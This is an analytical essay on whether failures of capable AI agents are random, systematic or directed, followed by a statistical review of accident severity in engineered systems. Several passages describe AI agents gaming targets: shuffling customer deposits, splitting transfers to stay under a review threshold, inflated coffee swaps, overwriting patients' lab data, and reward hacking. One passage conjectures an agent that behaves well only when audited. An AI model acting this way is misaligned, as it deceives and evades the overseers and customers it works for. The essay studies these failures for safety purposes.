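# Are Failures of Capable AI Systems Likely to Be Random or Directed?

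## What it means for a failure to be random, systematic or directed

Capable AI systems sometimes cause harm that neither their makers nor their users intended, and researchers disagree about the usual cause. Some expect malfunctions, errors that serve no purpose, as when a valve sticks. Others expect systems to work competently toward something nobody asked for. The answer affects how to make these systems safe, because backup parts and quality control protect much better against breakdowns than against a system that finds ways around them.

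A company might let an AI bookkeeping agent read invoices, write ledger entries and pay suppliers without a person approving each step, then find at the end of the quarter that money has gone to the wrong places.

A *random failure* is one that serves no purpose and whose occurrence and form vary by chance. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might occasionally mistype. It pays $1,480 on an invoice for $1,840, and a week later it sends a transfer to the wrong supplier because one digit of the account number is wrong. The errors favour nobody, and if the company ran the same invoices through the agent again, other payments would go wrong.

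A *systematic failure* recurs in the same way under the same conditions because of a fixed flaw, without adapting to reach any outcome. For example, the agent might instead cut off every fraction of a cent when it converts currencies. Foreign suppliers would then receive slightly too little, never too much, and processing the same invoices again would produce exactly the same shortfall. These small errors add up. *The deadly consequences of rounding errors* (Varshney, 2019) describes a new index at the Vancouver Stock Exchange that fell steadily in the early 1980s for no apparent reason. The software was cutting off the last decimal place at every recalculation instead of rounding it. After 22 months the index stood near 525 when it should have stood near 1,099.

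In a *directed failure*, the system competently works toward an unwanted outcome, or toward a wanted one by forbidden means, and adapts when something obstructs it. Suppose instead that the company has told the agent that the operating account must hold at least $500,000 at the end of each month. On the last afternoon of the month the account is short, so the agent moves customers' deposits into it and moves them back the next morning. The monthly report shows no shortfall. When the company locks the deposit account, the agent draws on the tax reserve.

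The idea behind that last definition appears in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; first published in 1890), which compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card placed in the way, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. The filings can only follow a fixed path, while Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end. James took this as the mark of a mind, but an accident investigator doesn't need to go that far. In one of James's own examples, a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and if an experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use its left. We can predict that the acid will come off without deciding what the frog feels. Likewise, "directed" describes behaviour under obstruction and doesn't imply consciousness or malice.

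Directedness is also a matter of degree. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradition in which people attribute goals because doing so explains and predicts behaviour. On that approach, behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that an aim predicts it better than a fixed mechanism does. In one borderline case, the researchers had a language model navigate to a goal square through a maze containing a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward it. This could reflect a weak pull toward keys or only a habit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such questions have no objective answer, because attributing a goal only shows how well a formal model fits the system. That may well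 be right for the key, but it matters less in the bookkeeping case, where the company mainly needs to know whether locking one account will stop the transfers and can use the better-fitting model to find out.

### Agents and their training

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. A program picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result is added to the text the model uses to produce its next command. Many models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six such agents run coffee farms, roasting firms and shops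 in a simulated economy by typing commands that list goods, make offers, send messages and pay invoices. Each business takes hundreds to thousands of actions over 90 simulated days.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's numbers until it predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. This second stage matters more for whether failures are directed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers.

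Failures can be random because a model samples from probable continuations, and one early choice can change the rest of a long run. In *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, from the AI company Mercor, every model attempted 160 accounting tasks eight times. The best result for solving tasks at least once was 21.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1, but no model fully solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight tries. Muse Spark therefore solved at least 19% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, although nothing had changed between them. On another 58% of the tasks, every model failed every time. Such consistent failure isn't evidence of an aim because, as Arghal and colleagues warn, it may only reflect limited ability.

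### The engineering distinction and its gap

Safety engineers separated random from systematic failures long before language models existed. The standard form of the distinction is in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some form of degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure, according to *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can eliminate it. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a systematic failure begins with someone's mistake, which goes undiscovered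 until a particular condition triggers the failure. The same failure then occurs whenever that condition recurs, though in theory correcting the mistake prevents it from ever returning. Software faults belong to this class.

Engineers treat random and systematic failures very differently. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committees decided to count only random failures when calculating failure rates, because they thought a change could fix systematic ones permanently. Redundancy helps with random failures, since two valves seldom wear out at the same time, but it doesn't help when two copies of a program have the same rounding fault, because they fail together.

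The distinction between random and systematic failure is less clear than the standard suggests. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objected that a stray photon can flip a bit in memory, which is surely random but hardly counts as degradation. Trained components make the distinction even less clear. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) concerns an image detector that behaves deterministically and systematically, yet the safety calculation models its failures as random because the images arrive at random. The bookkeeping agent's typing errors don't fit the standard's wording either, because they come from the way a program samples text and no part has worn out. The definition of random failure used here therefore requires chance but not wear. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments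 and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concludes that methods built around random part failures will miss the design problems that cause systematic ones.

Random and systematic failures don't adapt to safeguards. Suppose the company now requires a person to check every payment above $10,000. The check catches large typing errors, while small ones and the rounding fault continue as before. The company can predict these effects fairly well from past records. But the agent that borrows customers' deposits starts moving them in pieces of $9,900. Past records are misleading in this case because the form of the failure depends on the safeguard.

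Brown and Cox (2011) worked this problem out for human attackers in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and a success against an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths to 200,000 at either. A defender using a standard analysis predicts attack B and protects only that target, which saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Splitting the defence then saves an expected 576,000 lives (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The argument applies to an AI agent only to the extent that the agent searches for alternatives, which an earthquake does not do.

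Some AI systems change their means to the same end when the rules change, at least in simulation. Sugiura and colleagues put OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in charge of two rival roasting firms and gave each a net-income target of $8,000 in 30 days, with replacement as the penalty for missing it. The accounting rules booked a sale as income on delivery and kept purchased goods on the books at cost. In all three runs, the firms exploited this with swaps at inflated prices. In one run, they sold each other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost, and each booked almost $12,000 of profit. The researchers also ran the simulation with a rule that writes overpriced stock down at the end. Inflated swaps then occurred in only one run of three. The agents instead used the market price on which the new rule relied. They stopped selling specialty coffee to shops and sold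 it to each other at the highest price the rule would accept. These were separate runs, so no agent had to adapt to the new rule partway through. Still, the agents pursued the same target by different means under the new rule, which fits James's contrast.

This failure could also be called systematic, because it has a cause in the design, a target with a threat attached, and a design change removes it. Adding a single sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, ended the inflated trades. But sorting failures by cause only helps engineers find the right repair. It doesn't help them predict what happens if the repair misses the cause. If the coffee firms' first scheme is blocked but its cause remains, a second one appears. Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security runs into the same difficulty. Safety covers the harm a system does to its surroundings, and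 security covers the harm that often-adversarial surroundings do to the system. A directed failure is hard to place in either category because it starts inside the system but responds to defences as an intruder would.

### What a directed failure can aim at

Calling a failure directed leaves open what it is directed at, and much of the danger depends on that.

The object of a directed failure may simply be the assigned task. The agent that shuffles deposits does so only to reach the month-end figure its employer requested. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 situations in which a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. Without evidence, the agent declared the other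 25 patients' laboratory results to be probable data-entry errors and overwrote them all with passing values. Across twelve models, the share of runs with such violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The situations were designed to put pressure on the agents, so these figures don't measure how often such violations happen in ordinary use. The harm can be serious, but it stays tied to the task, and the person who sets the task has some control over it. In the coffee simulation, for example, the instructions had left the choice of means entirely to the agents, and a prohibition worked.

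A system may also pursue a proxy, a goal that went along with high scores in training but was not what the developers meant. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that was supposed to learn to grab a ball with a claw, with human supervisors judging its attempts by camera. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A bookkeeping agent rewarded in training for balanced ledgers might invent entries to make them balance. It could do this for every company that uses it, even if nothing in the instructions pressured it to, and rewording one company's instructions would not remove the cause, which lies in the training.

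The worst object would be an aim of the system's own that persists from task to task. Ngo and colleagues describe a system as planning toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An example would be a bookkeeping agent that diverts money to buy itself computing time at one company after another, but keeps honest books wherever an auditor is likely to look. Ngo and colleagues argue that a system with broad aims of this sort would tend to gather resources, avoid shutdown and hide such behaviour during training. They present this as conjecture that still lacks firm evidence. If they are right, a clean record is much less reassuring here than for the other two objects, because the aim itself would produce good behaviour under observation.

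A single diverted payment could result from any of these aims or from a typing error. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about what the agent does when conditions change.

### Frequency, severity and aim

Arguments about AI failure often conflate how frequently systems fail, how much damage a failure does, and whether the failure is aimed at anything. Engineers routinely separate frequency from damage. Khlaaf defines risk by both the probability and the severity of a hazard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the safety levels in IEC 61508 set the permitted probability of a dangerous failure according to its consequences.

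A failure's frequency, its severity and whether it is directed can combine in any way. A lost decimal point can turn a payment of $40,000.00 into one of $4,000,000, a random failure that might happen once in ten years and ruin the company. An agent that moves a $30 expense into next month to stay within budget commits a directed failure that hardly anyone would notice. A systematic rounding fault can occur on every conversion and cost less than a cent each time. A falling error rate therefore doesn't show whether the remaining errors are small or whether they are directed.

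There are three views of how capable AI systems will fail. One is that malfunctions are mostly harmless, because an error that serves no end will usually just spoil the task. A second, which Hägele and colleagues favour, is that failures will mostly lack a consistent aim but will sometimes be very severe, like industrial accidents. A third, which Ngo and colleagues defend, is that systems will increasingly pursue wrong goals as they grow more capable, for instance because a goal that worked well in training diverges from the intended one in new situations (goal misgeneralization). Accident records can help decide between the first two views, which disagree about the size of losses. They cannot show whether AI systems will come to pursue wrong goals, because a loss of a given size can occur with or without an aim behind it.

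## The view that malfunctions are mostly harmless

Most broken machines just stop working. A car with a dead fuel pump coasts to the side of the road, and a program with a bug usually crashes. Many people who doubt that AI will cause catastrophes expect its malfunctions to be like this, little more than a nuisance to the user.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gave one version of the argument in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He wrote that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of conditions, and that the failure of any one would prevent the disaster. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five in 2014: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources "accidentally or maliciously", and nobody manages to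 pull the plug. Winfield called the risk "not impossible" but "improbable".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect ordinary safety engineering, market pressure and some regulation to limit accidents, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. They think even agents trained to maximise a single badly chosen score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world settings.

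Some people who worry about directed failures also consider malfunctions less dangerous. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing harm from AI that knowingly acts against its developers. They leave mistakes out of those plans because they consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely.

### Why chance seldom produces a catastrophe

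There are far more ways to arrange a complicated system badly than well, so a random change nearly always makes it worse at its job. If one character changes at random in a command the bookkeeping agent has typed, the computer will probably reject the command. Or suppose a bank uses eight-digit account numbers and has a million accounts. There are 100 million possible numbers, so a payment to a random one has a one in a hundred chance of reaching a real account, and otherwise it bounces.

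Large harms also seem to require many steps in the right order. To steal the company's money, for example, the agent would have to open an account somewhere, get around the payment limits, falsify the ledger and put off the auditor. Suppose the plan needs 20 steps, and a random action has a 1/10 chance of being the right one at each step. The plan then succeeds with probability (1/10)^20, or 10^−20. An agent that made a billion attempts a day would need about 270 million years, on average, to succeed once. Even with a million such plans, the probability that an attempt completes any of them is at most 10^−14.

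This is a good argument against long harmful plans arising by accident, but it only works if the steps are chosen at random. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.9 completes all 20 about 12% of the time. If it can keep each step that works and retry the ones that don't, it needs only about 200 tries on average, even if each try has a one in ten chance of working. But an agent that keeps whatever brings an outcome closer is failing in a directed way, so the calculation doesn't show that it is unlikely to complete a harmful plan.

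Winfield's list needs different treatment because his conditions aren't lucky guesses. If the five conditions were independent and each had a probability of 1/10, all of them would hold one time in 100,000, but if each had a probability of 1/2, all would hold one time in 32. They also aren't independent, since an AI that fully understands how it works is more likely to succeed in improving itself, so a scenario with many conditions can still be fairly likely.

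The view also relies on safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor list several that engineers already use. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when some measurement crosses a limit. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. Shah and colleagues argue that standard practices such as testing can sharply reduce mistakes because no adversary is trying to defeat them. They also recommend adding automatic checks on an AI's actions, releasing systems in stages and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. The argument from safeguards is strong for random and systematic failures.

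### Harms that need only one wrong step

Some harms don't require a plan. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the system didn't foresee. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The line burns out and the power fails. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft to one missing hyphen. An AI agent with the right permissions can delete a company's database with a single command.

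Even when a harmful outcome takes 20 steps, the steps rarely all have to happen by chance, because the agent can carry out most of them as part of its normal work. Suppose the bookkeeping agent pays all the company's suppliers in one batch. Nineteen of the steps, such as logging in and building the payment file, are routine, and it gets each of them right 99% of the time. Its only error is loading an old supplier list, which happens one time in a thousand. The probability that the money goes to the wrong people is then 0.99^19 × 0.001, or about 1 in 1,200.

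Destroying things also takes less precision than building them. If most random changes to an AI system make it worse, then most random changes to a ledger or a power grid make those worse too. A broken agent makes such changes only if it keeps acting, but when it controls a machine such as a ventilator, stopping is also harmful.

A capable agent's errors are also very different from random noise. Because a language model picks likely continuations, its mistakes are often valid commands that do the wrong thing. The bookkeeping agent is more likely to pick the wrong name from the company's list of suppliers than to send money to a random eight-digit number, which is unlikely. Every account on the list is real, so the payment doesn't bounce.

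For this reason, better agents can make fewer errors and still do more damage. Suppose an early agent gets 10% of its commands wrong, but only one in twenty of the wrong commands runs. Its successor gets 1% wrong, but nine in ten of those run. The error rate falls tenfold, but the number of wrong commands that run rises from 5 to 9 per thousand. These numbers are invented, and a real agent might improve on both measures. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, similarly argues that in many failures the AI doesn't do much, whereas a failure that kills everyone requires the AI's builders to have gotten a great deal right.

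*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) disagrees with Shah and colleagues about how much malfunctions matter. It warns that even if researchers solved misalignment, "pure malfunction" could still make AI systems behave in unpredictable and uncontrollable ways. Its example is much milder. Users found that certain prompts made OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 give bizarre responses. The power-grid example is better evidence for the warning, although Shah and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from it.

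Safeguards would catch many of these errors, but people easily overestimate how well several safeguards work together. If four safeguards each miss one error in ten and fail independently, only one error in 10,000 gets past all four. Safety engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises this model for treating failure as random when risk depends on how the whole system is built.

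Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes a death at a plant whose management had weakened every barrier against a toxic gas it produced. The gas had no colour or smell, and the plant's old detection and alarm system often broke down. Managers refused to replace the system and cut the maintenance staff by a third. A rule required workers to test for gas before they entered the area, but supervisors let them skip the test. Detection and alarm both failed, and a worker walked in without testing and died.

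A single error can also spread through many copies of a system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. They see this as a reason to prevent such concentration of control. Their analysis excludes military AI.

### Do minor accidents predict serious ones?

The idea that most failures are minor has a long history in workplace safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 (91%) cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 (0.3%) causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

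Heinrich also believed that minor and major accidents mostly have the same causes. If so, preventing minor accidents should prevent major ones in proportion, and a company could estimate its risk of a major accident by counting its minor ones. This would be convenient in AI, where small errors are plentiful and easy to study.

The evidence for the ratio is poor. Manuele tried to find Heinrich's research and couldn't, so only the figures in his books remain, and Heinrich changed his description of them between editions without explanation. In the first edition all 330 accidents had the same cause, in the second they were merely similar, and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition mentioned a study of more than 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of those would have been no-injury accidents, and companies rarely kept files on such events. Manuele also applies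 the ratio to a construction worker who backs into an open hole on the tenth floor, and it implausibly gives the worker ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

Many people also misread the top of the triangle. Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer as major, and that included almost everything that needed more than first aid. So his ratio can't be used to estimate how many minor accidents occur for each death.

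Later data suggest that serious accidents don't fall as fast as minor ones. Manuele compares US workers' compensation claims from 1999 and 2003. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell by only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 by about a fifth as much. Taubitz, General Motors' global safety director in the late 1980s, recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Senior managers were hard to persuade because they believed in the triangle.

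The most detailed test is *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), which used data from 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to examine whether accidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Mines with more working hours tend to have more accidents of every kind, so Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and for the other types of incident. With these controls, each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 1.37, compared with 6.6 without them. Each injury that caused lost working days multiplied the odds by 1.01, compared with 1.10 without the controls, and the 1.01 figure is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

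Each incident without injury still raised the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.02, but these incidents were not trivial. US mines must report roof falls, explosions, long-burning fires and failures of hoisting equipment even if nobody is hurt. An event's potential harm may therefore be the better warning sign. Manuele likewise allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a high-energy source, such as powered vehicles or electrical contacts.

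Other studies are more favorable to Heinrich. *Heinrich Revisited* concludes that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths the following year, though with significant caveats. It uses the same government agency's records as Yorio and Moore, so it isn't an independent check. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) finds that accidents become rarer with severity according to a power law in every US job category, and treats this as evidence of a common origin. But different causes can produce similar curves. A power law also has a heavy tail, which suggests that very large accidents are not negligible.

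*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 years of records from ten construction organisations. It found no discernible association between deaths and the rate of recordable injuries (mostly those needing more than first aid), and attributed 96–98% of the variation in that rate to chance. With so much noise and so few deaths, the study could have missed a weak association, but one that weak would be of little use for prediction.

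A company should be similarly careful with its AI agent's error log. It can learn little from ten thousand rejected commands about how often the agent will load the wrong supplier list. It would learn more from high-stakes near misses, such as a clerk stopping a million-dollar payment to the wrong supplier.

Bostrom warns of a related mistake in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an extract from his book. He imagines self-driving cars and military robots having fewer accidents as they improve, until people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. The trend could then reverse through a directed failure rather than a malfunction, because a sufficiently capable system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

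The view is most defensible as a claim that the harm from undirected failures is limited in practice. How reassuring this is depends on how high the limit is. Shah and colleagues reserve the word "severe" for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and they concede that human mistakes rarely cause severe harm partly because the bar is so high. An explosion that kills everyone at a refinery would fall below it. A more useful claim is that safety margins, limited permissions and shutdowns keep losses well below the scale of an industrial disaster. If so, the size of the largest accident on record should level off as a technology accumulates years of use, and common, moderate accidents should cause most of the total harm. The claim fails for any technology whose worst accidents keep getting larger, or where a few accidents cause more harm than all the others combined.

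## How accident severity is distributed in engineered systems

Nuclear plants, airliners and power grids have been failing for decades, and people have recorded the failures of each and the damage they caused. We can use these records to check whether moderate accidents cause most of the harm and whether the worst ones eventually stop getting larger. Both depend on the *severity distribution*, which is how often failures of each size occur, given that a failure has occurred.

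### From a list of accidents to a curve

To measure the severity of accidents, researchers first have to decide what counts as an accident and how to calculate its cost. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool compiled the list behind the best-known nuclear studies by searching archives and press reports for accidents at nuclear facilities that killed someone or destroyed at least $50,000 of property. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) uses a longer version of this list. It calculates the cost of each accident by adding up the destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death.

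The choice of measure can change which accidents look worst. On a logarithmic scale of radiation released, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania scores 7.9 and the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan scores 7.5, although Fukushima cost about 60 times as much.

Minor accidents often go unreported, so researchers usually set a threshold and study only the losses above it. Wheatley and colleagues use $20 million. Eckle and Burgherr (2013), in *Bayesian Data Analysis of Severe Fatal Accident Risk in the Oil Chain*, count only accidents that killed at least five people. Unreported accidents below the threshold don't affect the shape of the curve above it, but they do mean that the typical failure is milder than the typical recorded one.

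The curve itself shows, for each amount x, the share of losses greater than x, written P(loss > x). If 12 of 60 accidents cost more than $1 billion, the curve stands at 0.2 there. Researchers then look for a formula that fits. On an exponential curve, adding a fixed amount to x always cuts the share by the same factor. If another $100 million halves it, another $1 billion cuts it about a thousandfold. On a Pareto curve, also known as a power law, *multiplying* x by a fixed amount cuts the share by the same factor:

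P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss and α is the *tail exponent*. A lognormal curve, on which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, can look like a Pareto curve over a wide range but eventually falls faster. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a Pareto curve is a straight line with slope −α, a lognormal curve bends gently downwards, and an exponential curve drops steeply. Pareto and lognormal curves both have *heavy tails*, which means that very large losses are rare but still far more common than they would be under an exponential curve.

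Suppose we want to estimate α from five losses above a threshold of $20 million: $25, $40, $70, $200 and $2,000 million. Dividing each by 20 and taking natural logarithms gives 0.22, 0.69, 1.25, 2.30 and 4.61, which add up to 9.08. The estimate is the number of losses divided by this sum, 5/9.08, or 0.55. Its standard error is roughly α/√n, about 0.25 here, so an estimate from five losses is very imprecise. Researchers also raise the threshold step by step to see whether the estimate stays the same, as it should if the tail is Pareto.

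Published exponents are easy to misread because papers use two conventions. Some report the exponent of P(loss > x), which is α. Others report the exponent of the density, which measures how common losses close to x are. P(loss > x) is proportional to x^(−α), and the density is its steepness, which is proportional to x^(−α−1), so the density exponent is larger by one. A density exponent of 1.7 is therefore the same result as an α of 0.7. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives both formulas. All the figures below are for α.

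### What the exponent implies

Small differences in α have very large effects. The table shows how often a loss exceeds 10, 100 and 1,000 times the minimum under two Pareto curves, and under an exponential curve with the same median as the heavier-tailed Pareto curve.

| Loss greater than | Pareto, α = 0.7 | Pareto, α = 2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 |
| 100 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 × 10^17 |
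| 1,000 | 1 in 126 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^178 |

With α = 0.7 and a minimum loss of 1, the median loss is 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, but about one accident in 126 causes a loss above 1,000. With α = 2, the median is about 1.4, and one accident in a million causes a loss above 1,000. Under the exponential curve, losses that large effectively never happen.

When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite. Sorting the losses into ranges of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on shows why. With α = 0.7, losses in each range are ten times as large as in the range before and one fifth as common, so each range adds twice as much to the average. There is no last range, so the sum grows without limit. With α = 1, every range adds the same amount, and the total is still infinite. With α = 2, each range adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and the average settles at 2.

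No real loss is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the money in the world is finite but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the recorded losses better. An infinite mean can arise from something as simple as dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. But *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that one can never be sure any real dataset came from such a model.

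In practice, when α is below 1, the average loss depends mostly on the largest possible loss. With α = 0.7, raising the limit on losses from 1,000 to a million raises the average from about 16 to about 145 but hardly changes the median. An average computed from a short list of losses will usually be too low, and it will tend to rise as the list grows.

The largest single loss also makes up a large part of the total. With α below 1, the total in a large sample averages 1/(1 − α) times the largest loss, or about 3.3 times when α = 0.7. One accident then causes roughly 30% of all the damage, no matter how many accidents there are. Among 1,000 losses from an exponential distribution, the largest would typically make up less than 1%.

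Spreading the risk doesn't help in these conditions. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, describes a proof that holding shares in several such risks is worse than holding one risk of the same total size. Suppose an insurer covers half of each of two plants instead of all of one. With α = 2, this halves its chance of any given very large loss. With α = 0.7, it raises the chance by about 23%, because the insurer is now exposed to two possible disasters, and half the loss from either can still be ruinous.

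### The nuclear record

In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) analyzed an early version of Sovacool's list, with 99 events from 1952 to 2009. They found a Pareto tail with α = 0.7 ± 0.1, and the estimate stays near 0.7 for all thresholds above about $30 million. The list ends two years before Fukushima, so the result doesn't depend on that accident.

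Engineers in the nuclear industry forecast accident losses by mapping the sequences of faults that could lead to an accident, such as a pump failing and then its backup, and multiplying the probabilities along each sequence. The forecast frequency of accidents falls steeply for losses above $1 billion, but the recorded frequency doesn't, so the forecasts understate the frequency of such accidents by a factor of about 100.

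The gap is smaller in a comparison that doesn't rely on dollar estimates. Even the most pessimistic of the usual forecasts is a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year, which implies about one case in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years up to then. There had been three, or five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately. Sornette and colleagues admit that numbers this small support only weak conclusions. They also warn that the loss database isn't reliable enough to justify policy recommendations.

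Nuclear accidents became rarer after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Sornette and colleagues put the fall at roughly 70%, although the yearly rates they give, 3.6 before Chernobyl and slightly above 2 afterwards, imply about 40%. The tail of the severity distribution didn't detectably change. They infer that new safety measures prevented many accidents but didn't make the remaining ones less likely to become disasters.

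Wheatley and colleagues analyzed 174 events and found that the tail of the loss distribution changed around 1980. There were 44 accidents above $20 million before that year and 59 after it. The median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became heavier. The frequency of the earlier losses falls exponentially with size, while the later losses follow a Pareto distribution with α between 0.5 and 0.6. If the distribution had not changed, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

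The costliest accidents show the same pattern. Eleven of the top 15 happened before 1980, but the top three all came later: Fukushima ($166 billion), Chernobyl ($32 billion) and Tsuruga in Japan in 1995 ($15.5 billion). Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946.

Better reporting could explain part of this. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that after Three Mile Island the industry may have both improved safety and reported more of its smaller accidents. Reporting more small accidents would lower the median even if nothing had become safer. Small accidents missing from the early record could also make the early curve look more exponential than it was, because their absence flattens the start of the curve. Underreporting of small accidents can't explain why the three largest losses came late.

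Fifty-nine accidents is a small sample, but if the tail is Pareto, the standard error of α is only about 0.07 and the estimate is safely below 1. Wheatley and colleagues note that an earlier study by Hofert and Wüthrich found values between 0.6 and 0.8. That study used a shorter version of the same list, so the rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from separate data would be.

More seriously, the curve may not be Pareto at all. When Wheatley and colleagues combined the accidents from before and after 1980, a single Pareto curve fitted badly, which they took as further evidence that the two periods differ. A lognormal curve fitted better, as did two Pareto curves joined at $800 million, with α = 0.27 below that point and 0.87 above it. The standard error on the 0.87 estimate is 0.16, so a true value of 1 or slightly more is quite possible.

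The choice among these formulas greatly changes the estimated frequency of the largest losses. About 1 in 48 accidents above $20 million would cost as much as Fukushima under the single Pareto curve, compared with about 1 in 450 under the joined curves and about 1 in 600 under the lognormal. Although the lognormal has a finite average, it still concentrates the damage in very few events. With the fitted values, the costliest 1% of accidents above $20 million would cause about 60% of the expected total. The dispute over formulas should therefore make us doubt any forecast of the next Fukushima, but it hardly affects the finding that a few accidents cause most of the damage.

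A Pareto curve might even underestimate the most severe accidents. The "dragon kings" in the title are extreme events that are larger than a curve fitted to the smaller events would predict, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable beyond some point. Four radiation releases stand apart from the others in this way, but the analysis includes only 15. The evidence is weaker still for the three largest financial losses since 1980, because chance alone would produce such a gap about 10% of the time.

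Damage must also have some upper limit, and Wheatley and colleagues calculated how the average loss depends on that limit. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, their curve for the period since 1980 gives an average loss of $1.5 billion per accident. The average rises to $5.4 billion if the limit is ten times higher and $20 billion if it is a hundred times higher, while the median stays near $70 million in all three cases. The researchers see no sign yet that losses are clustering near a limit, and they point out that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

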